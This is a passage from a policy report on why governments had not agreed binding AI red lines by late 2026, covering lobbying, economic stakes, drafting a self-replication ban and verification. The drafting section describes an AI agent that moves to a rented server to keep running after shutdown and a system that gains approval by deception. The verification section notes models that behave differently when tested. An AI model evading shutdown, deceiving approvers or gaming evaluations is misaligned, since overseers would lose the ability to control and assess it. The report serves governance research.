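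A negotiating mandate was less likely. Harris could have backed one in the General Assembly, and American support would have made the talks more attractive to US allies. Russia could still have blocked one in the forum on autonomous weapons, which works by consensus. The Biden administration had also opposed a binding instrument there, so Harris would have had to change that policy before trying to persuade Russia.

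She could not have brought a treaty binding American developers into force by December 2026. The Senate took more than three years to vote on four of the eight treaties in the table, and nobody had begun drafting one on AI red lines. American opposition under Trump was enough to keep a binding agreement from covering most frontier AI, but there would have been no such agreement by the deadline even without it. The opposition mattered more for the political agreement, which needed no Senate vote and could have been short.

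If Trump changed his mind, that might achieve more than electing a new president. The Senate approved all three arms treaties in the table that it considered under Reagan, George W. Bush and Obama, with five votes against the two Republican presidents' treaties combined and 26 against Obama's. Republican senators find it easier to support a treaty from their own party's president. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the missile treaty with it four years later. If Trump decided that some red lines would protect the American lead, he would have a better chance than Harris of finding twenty Republican votes.

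## Economic stakes and company lobbying

A treaty on AI red lines would restrict some of the world's most valuable companies, and most governments hope those companies' products will make their economies grow faster. These economic stakes could have prevented an agreement even without lobbying, because governments may not want to limit a profitable technology. Companies may also have talked governments out of limits they would otherwise have accepted.

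### The value of a general-purpose technology

AI is probably a general-purpose technology that most of the economy will use, like electricity or computing. Limits on such a technology can impose costs on hospitals, banks and farms as well as developers, so many government ministries have a reason to object. By contrast, few companies made landmines, and no other industry needed them.

Investors are betting on very large gains. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, Fortune reported in October 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share offering set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its prospectus,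 Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Forecasts of the wider gains vary a lot. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), expected AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over the same period. Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, because it relied on what AI could do at the time and models have improved a lot since then.

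A simple calculation shows why these forecasts matter to a finance minister. Suppose AI raises world output by 7% in equal steps over ten years, and a treaty delays the whole process by one year. Output is then 0.7% lower than it would have been in each of ten years, which adds up to

10 × 0.7% = 7% of one year's world output

or roughly $8 trillion. With a gain as small as Acemoglu's, the cost would be closer to $1 trillion. The calculation ignores any harm that the delay prevents, but either figure is a good reason to want strong evidence of danger before accepting a general slowdown.

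Red lines are not a general slowdown, however. Some of them would hardly affect growth at all.

### What each red line would cost

The table gives a rough judgement of what six prohibitions would cost, and the furthest step governments or companies had taken on each by early December 2026.

| Prohibition | What it would cost | Furthest step so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Almost no revenue | Political commitments by the United States, China and others |
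| Social scoring | Some government contracts | Ban in the EU, UNESCO recommendation |
| AI that helps people make biological weapons | Safeguards, and some legitimate use by biologists | Company thresholds with an exception for mitigated risks |
| AI that copies itself without authorisation | Some engineering work, little revenue | No agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Military advantages and a growing defence market | Agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus |
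| AI that improves itself without authorisation | The leading companies' fastest route to better models | No agreement |

If economic value were the main obstacle, governments would have made the most progress on the prohibitions that cost companies least. Their progress on nuclear launch and social scoring fits this well, as does the lack of any agreement on self-improving AI. But governments have also reached no agreement on self-replication, even though a ban would cost companies very little, so there must be another obstacle.

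It is also hard to separate the effects of economic value and national rivalry in this pattern, because the most profitable uses of AI tend to be the ones that governments think will make their countries powerful. The EU provides a cleaner comparison, since it is not a serious contender in frontier models. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's costly requirements for high-risk systems, after complaints that they would hurt European companies. It left the Act's bans in force, which suggests that economic worries can weaken expensive rules without undoing bans that cost companies little.

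A red line on AI self-improvement would conflict most seriously with companies' commercial interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of models. A company that gave up this method while its competitors kept it would quickly fall behind.

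The burden that a ban on unauthorised self-improvement places on companies depends on who can authorise it. If companies can authorise it themselves, the ban imposes no burden and changes little. If a government has to approve each step, the delay could be substantial. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. If a company trained a new generation every six months and could do nothing useful during the wait, this would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half.

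### How the chemical industry came to support a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that governments can ban the misuse of a valuable technology without losing the support of the industry that makes it. The convention, adopted in 1992, bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, but allows the same chemical for peaceful purposes in quantities that suit those purposes. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

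The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, with the strictest rules for those that have few peaceful uses. Companies must declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and international inspectors visit more than 200 industrial sites in a typical year to check that civilian plants are not making weapons.

The main American trade body for the chemical industry, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, helped negotiators design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. Its members didn't earn money from chemical weapons, and they wanted to distance themselves from the companies that had helped Iraq and Libya build weapons plants. They also obtained protection for trade secrets. The treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the association estimated that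 this could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected it.

Developers have little financial reason to oppose a ban on helping people make biological weapons, because they don't make much money from such help and a scandal could do them great damage. They would presumably accept some inspection if it protected their model weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy of the model) and applied equally to their competitors.

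The comparison is much weaker for self-improving AI. The chemical treaty left companies free to use their best production methods, whereas a limit on automated AI research would restrict the production method itself. Chemical companies also didn't expect one company to gain a permanent lead.

It also matters that the Reagan administration moved first on the chemical treaty, presenting a draft in 1984. The industry's support then helped a later president get it through the Senate. On AI, several leading companies asked for limits in the autumn of 2026, but the administration resisted.

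An industry's objections can also help to stop an agreement. Between 1995 and 2001, governments negotiated a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. American drug companies worried that routine visits would expose their trade secrets, and the Bush administration cited confidential business information when it rejected the draft in July 2001. But it also objected that inspections would endanger American biodefence work and would not catch cheats, so it might well have rejected the draft even if the drug companies had supported it.

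### How a company's wishes become a government's position

Companies have to influence a country's negotiating position through officials, because they do not vote on treaties themselves. They can lobby ministries and legislators, fund election campaigns, or supply the people who advise leaders and head delegations.

The best-documented case of lobbying over AI rules comes from the talks on the EU AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models that many other AI products are built on, and suggested codes of conduct instead. The French company Mistral had argued against such rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising it. The three governments wanted European companies to catch up with American ones, so they had their own reasons to listen to Mistral. They won lighter duties for many open models, but the final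 law still put binding duties on developers of the most capable models. Lobbying probably changed the text, though it didn't prevent a law.

A company's general appeals for regulation can differ from its specific requests to lawmakers, as OpenAI's record in Brussels shows. In 2022, OpenAI asked European officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as inherently high-risk, according to documents TIME obtained the following year. The final AI Act did not treat them that way. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders publicly suggested an international body for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A company risks little by supporting a distant global institution while it tries to soften a law that will soon apply to it.

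Several senior officials in Washington came from the industry. David Sacks, President Trump's best-known adviser on AI, is a venture capitalist. Sriram Krishnan joined the White House from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios worked at the AI data company Scale AI between his two periods in government. He supported international AI principles before that job and opposed global governance after it. This is weak evidence of company influence, because his party's views and the technology also changed in those years.

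### Lobbying and campaign spending

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, and about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Older technology companies each spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts the first-quarter total for eleven technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

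The newer companies' lobbying spending has grown quickly from a low base. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent roughly $6.5 million and Microsoft roughly $5 million, about as much as in previous years.

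The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in October 2025 that technology companies and associations were spending €151 million a year on lobbying in the EU, up by about a third from two years earlier. The figure covers all digital policy, so the share that concerns AI is unknown.

These sums are small compared with what is at stake. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would together spend $30 million a year on lobbying, a thousandth of what OpenAI alone was trying to raise. Companies may therefore care about a rule even when they spend little on lobbying, and heavy spending is poor evidence that they get what they want.

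AI companies and investors spent more on the November 2026 midterm elections, using super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million across races for 68 seats in Congress.

The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another main donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

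The spending had little visible success. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state law on AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Stan reports that in the general election, Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race failed, and most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

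Election results may understate the effect of this spending, because they do not show when a legislator drops a bill to avoid a fight. Leading the Future follows the model of a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a large fund to punish unfriendly candidates. But the networks partly cancel each other out, because Public First supports regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that favours AI safety rules, overlooked this when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

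Very little of this activity seems to concern international rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future's main aim as blocking state regulation. According to digi.no, the companies lobby to limit regulation and shape American policy on data centres and advanced models. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, so lobbyists have plenty of domestic legislation to work on. American disclosure forms don't require a company to state what it asked for, and nobody has to disclose a private conversation with a foreign delegation. Companies may therefore have lobbied against red lines without leaving a record, but no public document shows that they did.

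When companies do take positions on international questions, they often focus on China. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips was the most important factor the United States could control in keeping its lead. He also criticised the Biden administration for moving too slowly to extend that lead (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic later argued in a policy paper that democracies "must lead in AI development". These arguments support export controls, not a refusal to negotiate, but they strengthen the belief that losing the race would be disastrous, which makes governments less willing to accept limits.

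### Companies that asked for limits

Many people in the AI industry asked governments to act, which also complicates the claim that the industry blocked an agreement. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta AI's chief scientist).

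The letter's signatories argue that governments are needed because every company and country is under economic pressure not to slow down alone. As a result, even developers who want more time cannot safely take it. This is the assurance game again, with companies as the players. But the signatories asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for the slowdown itself or any prohibition.

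Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because such coordination can be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call for a slowdown.

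The White House responded with a voluntary one-page pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that it calls for several layers of control and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei described the accord as "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

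Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible American law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put evaluators inside companies, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then all called for strict limits on the same day.

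These appeals are stronger than anything the same companies had said in 2024, but they do not amount to support for the Global Call. Amodei considers a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to keep export controls on China while negotiating with it. His speed limit, which would begin as American law, is a waiting period after which a company may continue, so it is closer to a threshold than to a red line.

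The companies are divided internally too. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter while its president was funding a campaign for light regulation. A minister could therefore have found evidence that OpenAI supported limits and evidence that it opposed them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the companies want limits because these would protect them from competition. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests, for example by supporting requirements that only large companies can afford. Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same possibility, and the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's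 fears "conveniently crush his competition".

In September, Sacks said that companies worried about the pace of AI development could slow down themselves, and that product liability should discipline the industry without an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Product liability lets people harmed by a product sue its maker, and its advantage is that officials don't need to predict which systems are dangerous. But it works poorly for the risks that most concern the Global Call's signatories, because a company can't pay for damage that far exceeds its value, and a lawsuit comes after the harm. The suggestion that companies slow down on their own also ignores the competitive pressure that the July letter describes.

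The details of Amodei's proposal are the best reply to the charge of regulatory capture. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and opposes any weakening of liability. A company that complied with the new law could still be sued. Companies seeking protection usually ask instead for a single lenient rulebook and immunity for those who follow it. In this respect, Leading the Future's demand for national rules that override state laws looks more like capture.

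This reply doesn't fully answer the charge. Anthropic is one of the leaders, and a rule that slows everyone would help the leaders stay ahead. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), Amodei's proposal of June 2026 would apply third-party testing only to models above a compute threshold. This would spare small start-ups but burden a challenger about to catch up. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have examined the commercial interests behind the company's policy positions, and Chinese officials would probably look for the same interests in any treaty the company supported.

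A rule can be good even if its supporters benefit from it. American chemical companies expected to gain exports from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that did not make the ban a mistake. The charge of self-interest has more force against licensing and testing requirements, where the details determine who can compete, than against a prohibition on helping people make biological weapons. In the negotiations, the charge probably mattered mainly because it gave opponents of regulation a reason to dismiss warnings from the people who knew the most about the technology.

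### Did lobbying change the American position?

Most of the recent spending came too late to have created the administration's position. The Republican platform of July 2024 already promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and in Paris in February 2025 Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation. Leading the Future was founded that August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent $37 million on lobbying since 2024, about half of it in 2026. But investors may have helped to form the position before it became policy. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, partly because they disliked Biden's technology policies.

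The events of September 2026 suggest that the administration did not oppose international rules mainly to please the leading AI companies, because its position did not soften when the heads of several of them asked for limits. At the UN, Trump and Kratsios both rejected global control of AI after Amodei's essay. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

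The companies had also lost standing in Washington. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that the government was losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals had a chilly reception outside his own company.

Companies have done better when they wanted fewer restrictions. In July 2025, the Trump administration dropped its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump. That December, six days after Anthropic's Chhabra argued for strict controls in the Senate, Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. Nvidia and Anthropic had asked for opposite policies, and Trump chose the one that promised more sales. He probably needed little persuading, but the H20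 reversal suggests that a company can change this administration's policy on a specific product.

Congress has been less willing to do what the industry wants. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Much of the industry wanted the ban, though Anthropic had opposed it.

The US administration would almost certainly have refused binding red lines even if AI companies had not lobbied at all since 2024, because it would still have disliked international bodies, wanted to stay ahead of China and hoped for rapid growth. The hope for growth mattered more than lobbying, but mainly for limits on frontier development, since it gives a government no reason to refuse a ban on AI control of nuclear launch.

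Company influence would probably matter more if an American president decided to negotiate. Officials would need technical advice from developers, and companies would have a draft to try to change. Companies might ask for an exception like the one for adequately mitigated risks in the Seoul commitments. Their support would also help in the Senate, as the chemical industry's did when the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. A united industry could make approval much easier, but AI companies were still far from united in December 2026.

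## The difficulty of defining what is forbidden

Governments must define what they are banning before they can enforce a ban, and several of the Global Call's examples are hard to put into legal language. Even governments that wanted a treaty on self-replicating AI could have failed to agree on what counts as self-replication.

### Uses, capabilities and behaviours

A red line can forbid a use of AI, a behaviour of a system, or a capability, which is something a model is able to do whether or not it ever does it. The table shows how a ban on help with biological weapons changes depending on which of these it forbids.

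| What the ban covers | Possible rule | Who must comply | What the text must define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Nobody may use AI to make a biological weapon | The user | The forbidden purpose |
| Capability | Nobody may release a model that can give a novice substantial help | The developer, before release | How much help is too much, and how to test for it |
| Behaviour | An AI system must not give such help, whoever asks | The developer and the operator | Which answers count as help |

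A model can have a capability without showing the behaviour. Developers train their models to refuse questions about weapons, so a model may be able to answer them but normally refuse. Such a model would comply with a ban on the behaviour but violate a ban on the capability. The choice between these bans matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them to stop refusing.

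In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and eight other experts write that governments usually control uses of AI by punishing violations afterwards, whereas bans on AI behaviours may also need design requirements. They concede that prohibited advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. Negotiators could avoid some of this difficulty by banning the capability and specifying a test, such as comparing novices who have a model's help with novices who don't. They would still have to decide how large a difference to allow.

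The campaign's own examples mix behaviours with capabilities. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* site lists self-replication as a behaviour, but its wording would prohibit systems "capable of replicating".

### The domains on which experts agree

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception. It defines deception narrowly, as a system's ability to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other four lines.

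The Global Call's organisers later held six workshops in five countries and reported that the same six domains came up at each. One of these workshops was the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that 76 experts from 16 countries discussed seven domains there. The table splits one of them, manipulation and children's safety, into two rows.

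| Domain | Beijing, 2024 | Athens Roundtable, 2025 | All six workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control, including self-replication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Children's safety | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI control of critical infrastructure | No | Yes | No |
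| Human rights and justice | No | Yes | No |

The first three domains are the most stable and also depend most on what a model can do. The workshops' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same campaign convened them all.

Human rights groups often mean something else by red lines. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), published days before the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva, lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems as red lines. None of these is on the Beijing list.

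Agreeing on a domain is much easier than agreeing on a rule. At the Athens Roundtable, participants disagreed about what counts as "material" manipulation. Some pointed out that any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary, because developers already use AI to train and improve other AI systems.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over whether red lines were a good way to govern automated research. One interviewee said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger, in this case AI rapidly building ever better AI. For example, a proposal from the Athens Roundtable would ban systems from updating their own weights while they run. That is fairly precise, but it would not stop an AI system from writing the code for its successor.

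*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers, bans both superintelligence and activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. This leaves a wide safety margin, but it would prohibit much more research, so governments would have more reason to refuse the treaty.

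### What twenty jurisdictions have banned

If governments had already banned dangerous capabilities at home, negotiators could have borrowed the wording of those bans. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) looked for such rules in 19 countries and the EU. It uses "middle power" to mean a jurisdiction, such as Japan, Brazil or the United Kingdom, that has no frontier developer but influences how others deploy and regulate AI.

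The five researchers searched official texts published by 30 July 2026, including laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They used an AI model to generate suggested classifications for many of the provisions, a researcher checked each against the original, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The researchers recorded where a completed search found nothing. They excluded defence and national security, so the results do not cover autonomous weapons or nuclear command.

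Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 concerned uses, 24 concerned capabilities, and 13 concerned harmful outcomes regardless of design or intent. About half of the bans on uses were in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None set a level of capability at which it took effect. Only one dealt with help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none dealt with offensive cyber capabilities.

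Rules on loss of control also varied widely. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales refers to limits on self-replication and to real-time kill switches. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice includes an obligation not to proceed. Negotiators could not simply merge these rules, because the first concerns harm, the second concerns design, and the last two concern procedure.

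Even numerical definitions differ. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall into the EU's strictest class but outside South Korea's.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that national practice largely could not serve as the basis for an agreement on red lines. Their conclusion is convincing for the most dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't show that those capabilities are too hard to define. Countries without a frontier developer have little control over how companies train models, so they would probably concentrate on how AI is used even if dangerous capabilities were easy to define.

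### "No AI may copy itself without human approval"

The Beijing statement rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve of this and assist with it. Even a law on self-copying, which seems like one of the simpler red lines, would have to define copying, approval and the responsible party.

Copying could mean duplicating a model's weights, starting another instance from existing weights, or training a new model with similar abilities. The Beijing statement is broad because it covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

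Approval could mean a decision about each copy or general permission in advance. The statement also requires human "assistance", which suggests a person must take part each time. But a person might approve a request without understanding it, or because the system lied about its purpose.

The responsible party has to be a person or a company, since a treaty cannot place duties on software. A developer controls how a model behaves on release, while an operator decides which computers and passwords it can use. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says developers must show national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. But any good coding model can copy files, and whether it can copy itself depends largely on whether it can access its own weights, which is often up to the operator.

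A loosely worded ban on AI systems copying themselves without human approval would forbid ordinary cloud services. Suppose a shop runs a customer service chatbot in a data centre. When many customers write at once, automated software starts more copies of the model, then shuts them down when demand falls. Nobody approves each copy. The shop could argue that the scaling software, not the chatbot, makes the copies, but this defence fails if the text defines "AI system" to include both. It also fails for AI agents that start copies of themselves to work on parts of a large task.

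A narrower text might forbid a system only from sending its weights outside its operator's computers without approval. This would allow the chatbot, but it would miss the dangerous case of an agent that rents a server, moves its instructions, memory and passwords there, and continues its work by calling the same model through an ordinary paid account. The weights would never leave the developer's computers, yet the agent could keep running after its operator switched off the original.

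A usable version could read as follows:

1. Each party shall prohibit anyone under its jurisdiction from releasing or operating an AI system that makes copies of itself beyond limits that a responsible person has approved in advance.
2. A copy means all or most of the system's weights, another running instance that continues its work on any computer or account, or a new model that the system has trained to have similar or greater abilities.
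3. The approval must state the maximum number of copies, where they may run and when they must stop. It is invalid if the system obtained it by deception.
4. Before release, the developer must show the national regulator that the system respects such limits in tests. The operator must record all copies and be able to stop them.
5. A technical committee of the parties shall set the tests and the highest limits that an operator may approve, and may revise both by a two-thirds vote.

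Under this text, the shop could approve up to 500 copies in one data centre for a month, and the agent on the rented server would be in breach. The committee's upper limits would stop a company from approving a million copies anywhere in the world. Lawyers would still argue about "similar abilities", and regulators would have to detect violations. But the example suggests that careful drafting can solve much of the definition problem, even for behaviour with no precedent in treaty law.

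### Human control of nuclear launch

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is easier to define. Only nine states have them, each already restricts who may order their use, and no ordinary business needs an exception. The United States and China expressed the principle in a single sentence in 2024.

The wording still leaves room for evasion. Participants at the Athens Roundtable warned that it would always be hard to tell whether a person was really deciding or "rubber-stamping" a machine's recommendation.

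In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. All nine nuclear-armed states either opposed it or abstained, although several had already promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution went further than those promises by covering whole systems, including those for situational awareness and planning.

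According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, by Mennesson and Harjani, France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover more risks. Mennesson and Harjani note that "human control" still needs a definition, but none of the objections they report was that the term was unclear.

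The nuclear-armed states therefore resisted one of the easiest red lines to define, even in a non-binding resolution. Mexico, which introduced the resolution, had stressed that it would create no new mechanism and have no budgetary implications.

### Treaties with vague terms

Governments have often adopted treaties without defining their central terms. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not specify where space begins. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state but not a nuclear weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, without listing the agents or the quantities.

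Negotiators can also leave details for a treaty body to settle later. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its lists of chemicals without negotiating a new treaty, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents. A similar procedure would suit AI because a test written in 2026 may be useless two years later.

The ban on cluster munitions shows that governments can agree to negotiate a ban before they define what it covers. In Oslo in February 2007, they promised to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians" but left open which ones those were. They settled the question fifteen months later in the final text, which exempts weapons that have fewer than ten submunitions and meet strict technical conditions. Governments have no legally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, yet most of the states at the Geneva conference in November 2026 were ready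 to negotiate.

Vague wording can help governments to agree because each can read the text in its own way, but this postpones the disagreement. The nuclear test ban treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion without defining the term, and the United States has since accused Russia of breaking the ban with very small tests.

This approach works less well for AI companies than for governments' own conduct. To fine a company, a regulator has to show exactly which rule the company broke, so under a vague treaty each country would have to write its own precise laws, and these might conflict. Vague rules also favour whoever interprets them. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, criticises companies' own red lines as often weak or vague, and so easy to reinterpret when a more powerful model arrives.

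### Did any AI text fail over its wording?

There is no public record of an international agreement on AI red lines failing because governments could not define its terms. Governments never began drafting one. The Council of Europe's convention had to define an AI system, and its drafters used the OECD's definition. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" because it did not want negotiations, not because the word was unclear.

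A government can also use vagueness as an excuse not to negotiate, by demanding perfect definitions first. One sign would be that it criticises every proposed definition and never offers its own. The Trump administration has mostly not used this argument. When it opposed a UN resolution on military AI in 2025, it warned, according to the Arms Control Association, against "creating a global governance regime", an objection that a better definition would not have met.

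The lack of precise proposals probably did more to slow sympathetic governments. After the launch, Segerie, one of the campaign's two lead organisers, agreed that the next step was to push for concrete red lines and mentioned running a workshop that day to prioritise them. A government that wanted to propose a rule on self-replication in New Delhi five months after the launch would have had to do much of the drafting itself. With a finished text, it could at least have asked other governments which words they would not accept.

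## The difficulty of verifying compliance

Even a clearly defined ban does little to reassure a government that cannot tell whether its rivals are obeying it. In an assurance game, each side needs evidence that the other is holding back, and verification would provide that evidence. If there is no reliable way to verify compliance with limits on AI, that could explain why the United States and China have accepted no limits on developing frontier models.

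### What a verifier has to establish

To check a limit on frontier AI, inspectors may have to establish who has the chips, what the chips are running, what the resulting model can do, and how people use it. Each step is usually harder than the one before. The first is easier because chips are physical objects, only a few companies make them, and housing a large number of them takes a conspicuous building. But inspectors can't see from outside the building what the chips are computing, so the second step requires access to things the owner wants to keep secret.

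Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if they don't find one, they may have asked the wrong questions. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. How a model is used is the hardest thing to check, because use continues as long as anybody has a copy, and inspectors would have to see what people ask and what the model answers.

A cap on training compute needs only the first two steps, but a ban on helping people make biological weapons needs the third or fourth. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also separates declared from undeclared computing. Inspectors can check a declaration against a site they are allowed to visit, but to rule out undeclared computing they have to show that a country has no hidden data centres.

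### The proposed methods

The table summarises the main proposals. The last column is a rough judgement of how ready each method was in 2026.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who bought new chips and where they went | Smuggled chips and many older ones | Customers and locations | Sales records exist, but no international register |
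| Data-centre inspection | Number and type of chips at a known site | Sites nobody suspects | Equipment and layout | Ready if the host agrees |
| Satellites and power records | Large sites | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Few | In use, though power records need local cooperation |
| Rerunning declared training | False statements about a training run | Runs that nobody declared | Code, data and possibly model weights | Early methods, untested against a hostile state |
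| Devices beside chips | Computing that does not match the declaration | Chips without a device | Data traffic | Needs research |
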